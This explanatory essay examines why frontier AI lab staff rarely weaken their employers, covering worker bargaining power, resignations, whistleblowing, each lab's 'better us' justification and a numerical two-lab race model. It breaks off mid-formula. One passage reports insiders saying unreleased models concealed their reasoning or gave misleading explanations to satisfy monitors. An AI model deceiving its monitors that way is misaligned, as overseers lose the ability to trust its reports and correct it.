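# Why staff at frontier AI labs hesitate to weaken their own company: the "better us than them" argument and its effects

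## What lab staff could do to slow their company, and why their beliefs matter

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI run others. Training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars or more, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and researchers and engineers who can make it all work together.

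Many of those researchers believe that what they build could cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research into making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In a September 2026 post, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best". Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced similar fears that week, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Outsiders may find it hard to see how someone can believe AI development could end in disaster and still think well of his employer's part in it. These beliefs matter because such people have a good deal of power over the outcome.

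### Why a lab depends on its specialists

Lab staff have power, first, because few people can do their work. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments called the loss of staff "potentially fatal" for a lab, far more so than for an ordinary technology company, where thousands of people could fill most posts. An accomplished technologist had once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That is one unnamed person's guess, and *Researchers United* adds that the number had since grown. Estimates of the whole AI talent pool in the late 2010s ran from about 22,400 to 300,000. They are so much higher mostly because they use a broader definition. Very few people with AI skills can push the frontier forward, and those few often have doctorates that took years to earn.

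Pay is a better measure than headcounts. In 2018, specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. By early 2025, standout researchers received $5 million or more, and as companies competed to recruit that year, some packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

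Scarcity gives AI workers bargaining power, which labour economists define as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argued that AI workers have this power because they are hard to replace and a lab cannot run on a skeleton crew. Its products need constant upkeep, so managers cannot wait out a dispute, while workers can find similar pay elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, made a similar point in 2019 when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

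Staff also know things that outsiders do not. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which Quartz reprinted. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are, and only weak obligations to share it with governments. California, Illinois and New York have since passed laws on AI safety. Even so, the public learned about some of the most worrying systems from employees. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of them said that internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to International Business Times UK's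 *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Customers cannot check such claims about unreleased models.

Staff power has limits. Leaders control the budgets, and probably no single employee can stop a release. Belfield thought the legal setting favoured employers, because few technology workers belong to a union and many have signed non-disclosure agreements that bind them even after they leave. He also expected staff to lose power if labs moved from research towards routine implementation.

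By September 2026 some employees worried that AI would soon do their own jobs. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), a researcher who had recently left a leading company told CNN that models able to improve themselves might "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power", since a company could replace many of its people with them. That month OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". If the researcher is right, employees who wait for clearer evidence of danger may have less power to act on it when it comes.

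### Costly actions

A costly action is anything staff do that could slow, embarrass or weaken their employer. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit* (leaving an organisation one objects to) from *voice* (staying and trying to change it). Lab employees can do either in several ways, and some actions combine the two.

The least public way for staff to slow their company is to refuse a task. A researcher may decline to work on a training run or to sign off a safety test, and the work waits until a manager finds someone else able and willing to do it. American whistleblower law typically bars employers from punishing workers who refuse to take part in breaking the law, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. It does not protect those who refuse work that is dangerous but lawful, which includes much of what worries lab staff.

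When someone resigns quietly, the company loses her skill and her knowledge of unfinished projects. It must recruit a replacement from a very small pool and train them. But she may take her knowledge to a competitor, or start one, as the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did. A resignation can therefore slow one lab without slowing the field, and may even speed the field up.

When someone resigns publicly and explains why, the explanation can harm the company more than the vacancy does. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, his post drew more than 170 million views within days, and members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies mind so much because they fear their own staff will conclude they are "the bad guys", which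 would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. On this view, a public resignation matters most for its effect on the colleagues who remain.

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone inside the organisation with the authority to act, or to a regulator or journalist outside it. It sets the company back by giving others the facts they need to open an inquiry, demand a correction or delay a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treated whistleblowers as a way to reveal systemic risks as well as misconduct. Legal protection is narrower, with some American statutes covering only breaches of law and others, such as New York's, extending to serious and specific risks to public health or safety. The signatories of the 2024 letter objected that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because governments did not yet regulate many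 of the risks that concerned them.

Employees can also act together. A joint letter embarrasses management and shows how many people might leave, while a strike stops the work. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Google is a very large company with many consumer products to protect, though, and neither protest concerned the pace of AI research.

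Signing a letter also takes little commitment now. Some AI workers joked in September 2026 that they had lost count of how many they had signed. Employees risk little by signing a letter that their chief executive signs too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that called for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). A slowdown that binds every lab leaves each company's place in the race roughly unchanged, whereas an employee who slows only her own lab makes it lose ground to its rivals.

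Finally, staff can side with a board or a regulator against management. A board can dismiss the chief executive, and a regulator can forbid or halt the company's plans, so employees who back either one help take decisions away from management. The Brookings author suggested that staff might elect a board member or form a works council like those that advise executives in some other countries.

Staff may be able to influence the details that determine how far a regulator can go. Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. He said that under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could seek an order to halt the training of a model, only one court could grant it, and it would lapse after 45 days. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the draft, on how far federal law would displace state laws. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to object, which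 meant asking them to support giving someone outside the company the power to halt their own work.

A credible threat from staff is sometimes enough to change a company's plans. By early October 2026, staff objections had led OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to drop part of his political plans. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the episode from internal messages. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) goes further and suggests that any deal the labs strike with the Trump administration or with one another will have to satisfy their top scientists.

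Employees who dissent also risk losing their equity or their jobs. OpenAI staff who refused to sign its confidentiality agreement on leaving stood to lose their equity, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave his up in 2024 so that he could criticise the company. More recently, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin thought the reasons the researchers said they were given were weak and probably pretexts. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but would not specify it. Whether or not the researchers were fired for dissent, their colleagues had reason to think that they could be.

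### Mission, company and leaders

In any industry, fear of being fired would be enough to stop many people from challenging their employer. Frontier labs also give their staff a moral reason not to.

A *mission narrative* is a company's explanation to its staff of why its existence and success are good for the world. At several frontier labs it includes some form of the "better us" argument, the argument that powerful AI will be built in any case, so it is better that a careful company (ours) leads than a careless one. After he resigned, Coxon singled out the first half of this argument, alleging that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race towards self-improving AI and had justified this by "a belief in its inevitability".

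*Deference* means letting company leaders judge what the mission requires, even when one's own evidence suggests a different answer. An employee who has weighed the question and agrees with her leaders is not deferring to them. Deference can be reasonable, since leaders usually know more than a researcher does about the company's finances, its talks with governments and the state of its rivals, though the researcher may know more about the model.

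People who work at a lab can be attached to it in several ways that are easy to confuse. Someone who believes in the mission wants a certain outcome, such as a safe passage to very powerful AI, and could in principle want it just as much while working for a rival, a university or a government. Someone loyal to the company is attached to the organisation and their colleagues, which often makes them slower to leave. Trust in leaders is a judgment that particular people are honest and competent and will do the right thing when it requires sacrifice.

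Staff sometimes hold one of these attachments without the other. Anthropic's founders still believed in building advanced AI safely when they gave up on OpenAI as the place to do it. Kokotajlo, too, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. Hubinger, by contrast, declared faith in his company's effort while saying that it had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.

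Staff may be attached to their company's leaders, its mission, or the company itself, and evidence that should weaken one attachment may not affect another. If leaders break a promise, staff have reason to trust them less, but the broken promise doesn't show that the mission was mistaken. If a competitor turns out to have better safeguards, the case for the company is weaker, but staff who care about the mission should welcome the news.

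The "better us" argument can link the three. If the world goes well only when a careful company leads, and this is the careful company, then the mission depends on its lead. Anything that could lose the company its lead then seems to harm the mission too, and an employee may come to see a resignation, a leak or a strict law as a harm to the world. The leaders decide which sacrifices the lead requires, because they hold the strategic information. In this way, a person who started out caring only about a good outcome can end up protecting a firm and trusting its executives without ever having decided to do either. The Brookings author noticed a mild form of this when he wrote that some staff may worry that using their power would slow their company down and make it less likely to succeed. He replied that companies that share power well with their workers can become more competitive, though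 he gave no figures.

It is an open question why staff who are frightened and powerful still do nothing that would hurt their employer. They may be right that weakening a careful lab could hand the lead to a worse one. They may be biased, and rate their own lab as more careful than they would if they worked elsewhere. Or the argument may be an excuse, conscious or not, and their real motives may be pay, friendships, absorbing work or fear of dismissal.

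Belfield's evidence gives some reason to doubt that AI workers are simply timid. In a small British survey from 2019, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Such statements appear sincere, but it is easier to say this than to give up the equity.

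Whether staff have a motive to believe an argument is a separate question from whether the argument is sound. An employee with a fortune in company shares has a strong incentive to believe that her resignation would only help a more reckless lab, but she may still be right.

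## What each lab says about why it must be at the frontier

OpenAI's founders made the "better us" argument before their company existed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and is included with much of the founders' other correspondence in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

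Founders of later labs kept Altman's premise that nobody could stop AI, but by then the company they distrusted was sometimes OpenAI.

### OpenAI: "someone other than Google"

Google had bought DeepMind, the strongest AI research company of the time, in 2014. Musk's distrust of Google was partly personal. In April 2026 he testified that OpenAI's founding went back to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). His account needs some caution, because he was suing his former partners and describing an old conversation. But his emails from the time show the same fear, including one from February 2016 in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won.

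The founders also planned to be better than Google, relying more on legal structure than on good character. In a June 2015 email that The Verge marked as one of the most important trial exhibits, Altman proposed a lab that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use was unclear. Researchers could become rich, but their gains would not depend on what they built. That November he planned bylaws under which the lab would need the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI later published that email.

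OpenAI publicly distinguished itself from Google partly by its openness, but its founders were less attached to openness than outsiders might have thought. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

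Recruitment was a large part of the mission's purpose. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Greg Brockman wanted wording that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire, and he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that cared about humanity winning. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. He told Musk that the new staff were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, by Brockman's account in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, the lab raised salaries by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Within a day of the launch, OpenAI's leaders were relying on both money and a moral contrast with DeepMind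 to keep people.

Three years later, OpenAI gave a more general reason for being at the frontier. In its 2018 Charter, which does not mention Google, it wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. OpenAI was claiming that a lab without leading models would have little influence over how society handles artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gave no evidence for this claim, and a reader in 2018 could have named academics and campaigners who had influenced the debate without building AI systems.

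Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat the claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. He wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that the main choice was between a few companies controlling superintelligence and many people sharing it. In 2015 he and Musk had feared that Google would gain such control, but by 2026 OpenAI was itself one of the few companies that might. Altman said OpenAI would put powerful AI in as many hands as possible, and he used this to justify buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue was still relatively small.

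### Anthropic: safety research that needs the largest models

By 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had helped build OpenAI's GPT language models, thought Altman was putting speed before safety, and they left with about 15 colleagues to found Anthropic, according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026).

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic believed that safety work depends on powerful models. In a conversation that Anthropic recorded among its co-founders, one of them said the whole reason they had scaled up language models at OpenAI was that they wanted to train models on human feedback, and the existing ones "weren't smart enough". In this method, people judge a model's answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. Founders may remember their motives as purer than they were, but if he is right, people worried about safety helped to produce GPT-3, which Anthropic's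 *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes as arguably the first modern large language model.

In that essay Anthropic gave its fullest public case for working on frontier models. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them earlier. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow, because the models that worry them most don't exist yet. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only large models could provide it. Buying access to another company's model would not be enough,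 since researchers must be able to look inside a model and retrain it.

Anthropic admitted that safety-motivated research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier". It called its position between these two risks a balancing act.

The case in *Core views* supports having models near the best available, but it doesn't show that Anthropic must have the best one. For a while, Anthropic acted as if being near was enough. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research first and began releasing Claude publicly only when the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic claims that Anthropic's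 leaders had given early staff and investors the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says that Anthropic later described its own releases, from Claude 3 Opus onwards, as advancing the frontier, but did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy. It is hard to prove what impression the leaders gave, but Anthropic's own account of 2022 makes the critic's version plausible.

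Vox describes a more demanding version from early 2026. In its summary of Anthropic's position, testing the fifth most powerful model would do little to reduce the gravest risks, because the most advanced systems are the ones that could cause havoc, so Anthropic has to build such systems itself. Staff who accept this version have much less room for delay. If the company only needs to be near the frontier, a pause of a few months may do the mission little harm, but if it must have the most powerful model, any pause could harm the mission.

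Some employees tie safety work to commercial and technical success just as closely. In *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety would involve, Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman wrote that the company's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". He wrote that Anthropic could lose that access by failing to find enough computing power or by botching a major run of pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large model.

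*Core views* gives less attention to the premise that AI is coming regardless than to the need for large models. Anthropic argued that progress was likely to continue because adding computing power had reliably produced better models. It said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated. It conceded that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development", but it did not estimate how much that work would speed things up. A reader raised this objection in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the essay. He thought the end result looked like an accelerated race, and guessed that from inside Anthropic the race felt out of its control. He argued that working out how to slow the race should be a top priority even if one granted Anthropic's other assumptions.

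### The race to the top

Anthropic wants to be at the frontier partly for research access, but it also hopes to change how other companies behave. Its leaders call this a *race to the top*, in which a leading company adopts safer practices and rivals copy them to avoid looking worse to customers, recruits or governments. "Ignite a race to the top on safety" is one of the company values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, though the phrase doesn't appear in *Core views*. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei contrasts this race with a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks. His main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy linking the capability of its models to required safeguards. Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, and Amodei hoped that others would follow.

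To start a race to the top, a company needs enough customers that its rivals notice. A lab that kept its models to itself could still study them, but it would put little commercial pressure on anyone. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its model to have, describes commercial success as central to the mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. This makes it hard for an employee to separate the company's sales from its purpose.

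Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, sees a contradiction in Anthropic's strategy, because pushing its rivals toward safer practices requires it to keep competing at the frontier of the technology it calls dangerous. He thinks rivals lose their incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue, but this is doubtful, since companies often copy a competitor because it is winning customers. He objects more convincingly that, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, this doesn't show that Anthropic caused them to act, since all three companies faced similar regulatory pressure.

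Amodei has made only a moderate claim. He told Michael Froman in an interview that Anthropic had often led on safety and other companies had often followed, but that sometimes a rival "do[es] something great and we follow them" (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He also contrasted Anthropic's record of keeping its commitments with the behaviour of some other companies. That contrast became harder to draw after the interview, when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026.

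### Safe Superintelligence, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Two more labs were founded by people who had fallen out with OpenAI. Sutskever left in May 2024, and a month later he and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence, whose only goal and only product would be a safe AI far more capable than people. They said their business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure. This is a criticism of OpenAI and contradicts Anthropic, whose leaders think a careful lab needs commercial success to have any influence. Sutskever and his partners thought selling products would distort the work, but a lab without products depends on investors, who have put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence and presumably expect a return. The founders also said they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

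Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. The Verge (2024) traced his departure to a lost contest for chief executive and to anger at OpenAI's decision to keep its best systems closed. It also reported trial evidence that suggests a different reason, in which Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind". When he launched xAI, he said its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. His theory of safety was that a sufficiently curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. This is a guess about how such an AI would think, and it requires much less of the company than the bylaws Altman proposed in 2015.

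Distrust of an existing lab helped produce OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The founders of each could say that its predecessor was too reckless, too closed or under too much commercial pressure. Each new lab also added a well-funded competitor, which made it slightly more likely that someone would build powerful AI soon.

Google DeepMind, the target of the first split, gives a simpler reason. It says it is working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone" and helps to solve humanity's biggest problems, with a "holistic approach to responsibility and safety". The statement does not mention rivals, and there was no other frontier lab for DeepMind's founders to distrust when they started the company in 2010. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the wording beside similar statements from other companies, and points out that all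 of them are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

Safety has played a smaller part in Meta's case for being at the frontier. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and urged people to "choose hope over fear". More recently he has promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Vox places Meta, Google and OpenAI closer than Anthropic to the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Accelerationists argue that if AI could help the tens of millions of people who have cancer and the 700 million who live in poverty, delaying it causes avoidable suffering and death. An employee who believes this has a reason not to slow her company even if she thinks it is no more careful than its rivals, because she would object to a delay at any lab.

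### Democracies before China

The "better us" argument also has a national form, in which "us" means the democracies and the feared winner is China. Amodei gave reasons for it in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, parts of which Vox and Dubach describe. He fears that an authoritarian government could use AI to read and analyse every conversation in the country. It could also replace soldiers, who might refuse to fire on their own people, with autonomous weapons. Dubach quotes his line that people cannot accept autocracy "in the post-powerful AI age". A year earlier, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wrote a newspaper article calling for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China.

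This version makes it hard to accept a slowdown that China does not join, because China could use the time to catch up. But if the aim is for a democracy to lead, it makes little difference whether the leading model comes from Anthropic or Google, and a researcher who moves between them hasn't weakened her side. Export controls also serve the aim, by slowing China without requiring anyone in America to hurry.

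Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows that a democratic government can also want uses of AI that a lab thinks dangerous. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a "supply-chain risk". In March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, which restricts the government while the case continues. Dubach reports that the judge called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". By then the Pentagon had reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was stricter than a rival on an important question and was willing to accept the consequences. But Vox concluded that one company's restraint may matter little if another company will supply what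 it refuses to.

### "Better than them" and "only us"

Discussions of these texts often confuse two claims. The comparative claim is that it is better for our company to lead than for a reckless rival to. The exclusive claim is that only our company can build powerful AI safely. Someone who makes the comparative claim has to keep checking it, because a rival might improve or her own company might get worse. The exclusive claim leaves much less to check, because the rivals' behavior no longer matters.

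The companies' statements support the comparative claim, that they would do better than some rivals, rather than the exclusive claim, that only they could succeed. Altman's first email was weaker still, since he wanted anyone but Google to develop AI first. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, and it promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to doing so first. Both statements assume that others could succeed. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that many groups should shape the future of AI, "not any one company or organization". Anthropic's clearest statement is in *Claude's Constitution*, where it calls its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it wrote, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave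 the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The plural "labs" allows for companies other than Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence's founders came closer to the exclusive claim when they described their company as the first of its kind, but a company can be the first to try something without being the only one that could do it.

Outside summaries can make stronger claims than a lab's own documents. Vox wrote, without a supporting quotation, that Anthropic "insists that winning the AI race" is critical to its safety goals. *Core views* and the *Constitution* argue for being at the frontier, but neither claims that Anthropic has to win. Critics who say that a lab thinks only it can be trusted need a source beyond its founding texts.

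Staff can still act on the exclusive claim without stating it. Suppose a researcher compares Anthropic with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI and decides that each rival is less careful. Each comparison may be reasonable, but there is now no rival she would be content to see ahead. She will therefore treat a loss of Anthropic's lead much as she would if she thought only Anthropic could succeed.

### What staff themselves believe

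Founders and executives wrote nearly all of these texts, and their employees may have joined for other reasons. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs for about an hour each, off the record, on their broad views about AI. In an interview recorded in June 2026, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she had asked each researcher what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years, and several called it a scary time.

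They were building AI anyway, for varied reasons. Some were optimistic about what it would do for humanity. Others were technological determinists, who think the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Some wanted to secure their own future before AI created a "permanent underclass" of people with no way to earn wealth. A few didn't care whether humans stayed in charge, or even preferred that AIs take over. One influential person told Sun he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Sun didn't think this view was common inside the labs.

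Only the determinists hold a recognisable part of the "better us" argument, the belief that AI will arrive on much the same schedule whatever one lab does. That belief alone gives an employee no reason to protect her company, since slowing it would do little harm. She must also believe that her company is the careful one before its lead seems to matter to the world. An employee who fears falling into the underclass has a stake in the company because her shares will be worth less if it falls behind, so evidence about safety may not change her mind at all.

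Sun also found that concern for social standing discourages caution. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for people who want to slow or regulate AI, and she thinks the label puts young people off careful work. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. If she is right, researchers can work on safety without losing status, but may lose some if they ask their company to slow down.

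Sun's interviews show that motives differ, but not how common each one is. Some of the researchers were her friends or acquaintances, and neither she nor Qureshi gave a count. Many of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 did so because they were alarmed, so they are probably more critical than their colleagues. Staff who defend Anthropic under their own names, as Hubinger did, know that their managers and teammates will read what they write. Most staff probably neither post nor talk to reporters, and there is very little evidence about how many of them believe their company's case for being at the frontier.

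## From "we are safer" to "do not slow us": the argument step by step, with numbers

The belief that AI is coming anyway is only one step in the "better us" argument. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever our company does.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. Our company is safer than the one that would otherwise get there.
4. Being ahead gives our company influence over its rivals and over governments.
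5. Our taking part adds little *race pressure*, the extra risk that arises because each competitor hurries when the others do.

If all five are true, the world is safer with the company at the front than without it. Anything that sets the company back then makes a catastrophe more likely, and so harms the company's mission.

Lab leaders rarely state the whole argument at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came close when he argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too quickly would be reckless. He said Anthropic had sought a middle way, which he identified with the race to the top. The argument depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much its presence speeds them up, but he estimated neither in that passage.

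### A two-lab example

The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values. Suppose only two labs, A and B, can build powerful AI, and each has an even chance of finishing first. Staff at A put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if A finishes first and 20 per cent if B does. They admit that A's presence in the race makes both labs hurry, and think this adds 4 percentage points to the risk whichever lab wins.

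If A stays in the race, the risk is 15 per cent, the average of 10 and 20, plus 4 points from race pressure, for a total of 19 per cent. If A drops out, B gets there without race pressure, and the risk is 20 per cent. A's staff can honestly conclude that keeping their lab in the race lowers the risk by one point.

The same sum works for any figures. Call A's chance of finishing first q. By staying, A replaces the rival's risk with its own in a fraction q of cases, but it adds race pressure in all of them. Staying therefore lowers the risk only if

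added race pressure < q × (rival's risk − own risk)

In the example the right-hand side is 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, and the added pressure is 4.

Small changes to the assumptions can erase or reverse this result. If A's staff have underestimated their lab's risk by two points, and it is really 12 per cent, staying and leaving both give a risk of 20 per cent. With five equally matched labs in the race, q falls to 20 per cent, and A can justify adding only 2 points of pressure. The example also assumes that B will certainly go ahead. If there were a one in ten chance that B would stop too once A had left, and no catastrophe followed in that case, leaving would give a risk of 18 per cent, which is lower than the risk of staying.

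Now suppose B's staff believe the reverse, that their own lab carries a 10 per cent risk and A a 20 per cent risk, and that their own presence adds the same 4 points. Suppose also that the two labs are in fact equally safe, with a 15 per cent risk each.

| | A's staff believe | B's staff believe | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if A finishes first, without race pressure | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Risk if B finishes first, without race pressure | 20% | 10% | 15% |
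| Risk if our lab leaves and the other goes on alone | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Risk if both labs race | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Each group thinks its presence lowers the risk from 20 to 19 per cent, but it actually raises the risk from 15 to 19 per cent. Nobody in the example is lying or greedy, and everyone has done the arithmetic correctly.

The staff of A and B can't both be right that their own lab is safer, but one group might be. If A's staff are right, A should stay, and B's presence does the damage, because A alone would carry a risk of only 10 per cent. An employee at A can't tell from her own confidence whether her side is right, since B's staff are just as confident.

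### What one employee's action seems to cost

Employees may have to decide whether to refuse a task, resign in public or support a strict law, but almost never whether their company should exist. Suppose an employee at A considers an action that would cut her lab's chance of finishing first from 50 to 40 per cent and change nothing else. By her own estimates, the risk becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 + 4 = 20 per cent, the same as if the lab had closed. On these figures, moderately weakening a careful lab seems as bad for the world as closing it.

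Her action can still reduce overall risk if it also makes her own lab safer or eases race pressure. The drop in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the safety gap, adds 0.1 × 10, or one point, of risk. To outweigh that, her action would have to bring either A's risk below 7.5 per cent or race pressure below 3 points.

Ten points is a large loss for one person to cause, though. If a public resignation cut A's chance by a single point, risk would rise by a tenth of a point, and A would need to become only about 0.2 points safer to offset that. A resignation that led managers to delay one badly tested model might achieve this. So an employee can accept the whole argument and still conclude that a particular act of dissent does more good than harm, even before she asks whether the lab could replace her. Her mistake would be to move from "this sets the company back" to "this harms the world"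 without comparing the loss with the gain.

The result changes if staff at B do the same thing. Both labs slow down, their chances stay equal, and neither loses ground to a lab its staff distrust, so any fall in race pressure lowers the risk with nothing to offset it. If both labs' staff won a slowdown that halved the pressure to 2 points, the risk would fall from 19 to 17 per cent, whether we use A's estimates, B's estimates or the true figures. They wouldn't have to agree about which lab is safer. This may be why lab employees have found it easier to sign joint letters. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

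A rule meant for every lab but followed by only some is no better than acting alone. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's rewritten policy, quoted an earlier argument that incomplete enforcement "could end up disadvantaging responsible actors" while irresponsible ones rush ahead. In the example, such a rule lowers A's chance of winning and leaves B as it was. Staff who believe the "better us" argument therefore have a reason to oppose weakly enforced rules and support well-enforced ones.

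### A model of "benevolent preemption"

The two-lab example leaves out money and when to release a system, both of which Tan (2026) includes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan uses the term "benevolent preemption" for racing because you believe a rival's safeguards are worse, and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified their haste this way.

In his model two players, which he treats as states such as the US and China, each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deploying costs a sum I. The system turns out to be aligned with probability p, which rises with the time spent on safety research, though with diminishing returns. If it is aligned, the player that deployed first gains its whole value V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer the same loss D. The expected payoffs are:

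- for the player that deploys first: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
- for the other player: −(1 − p) × D

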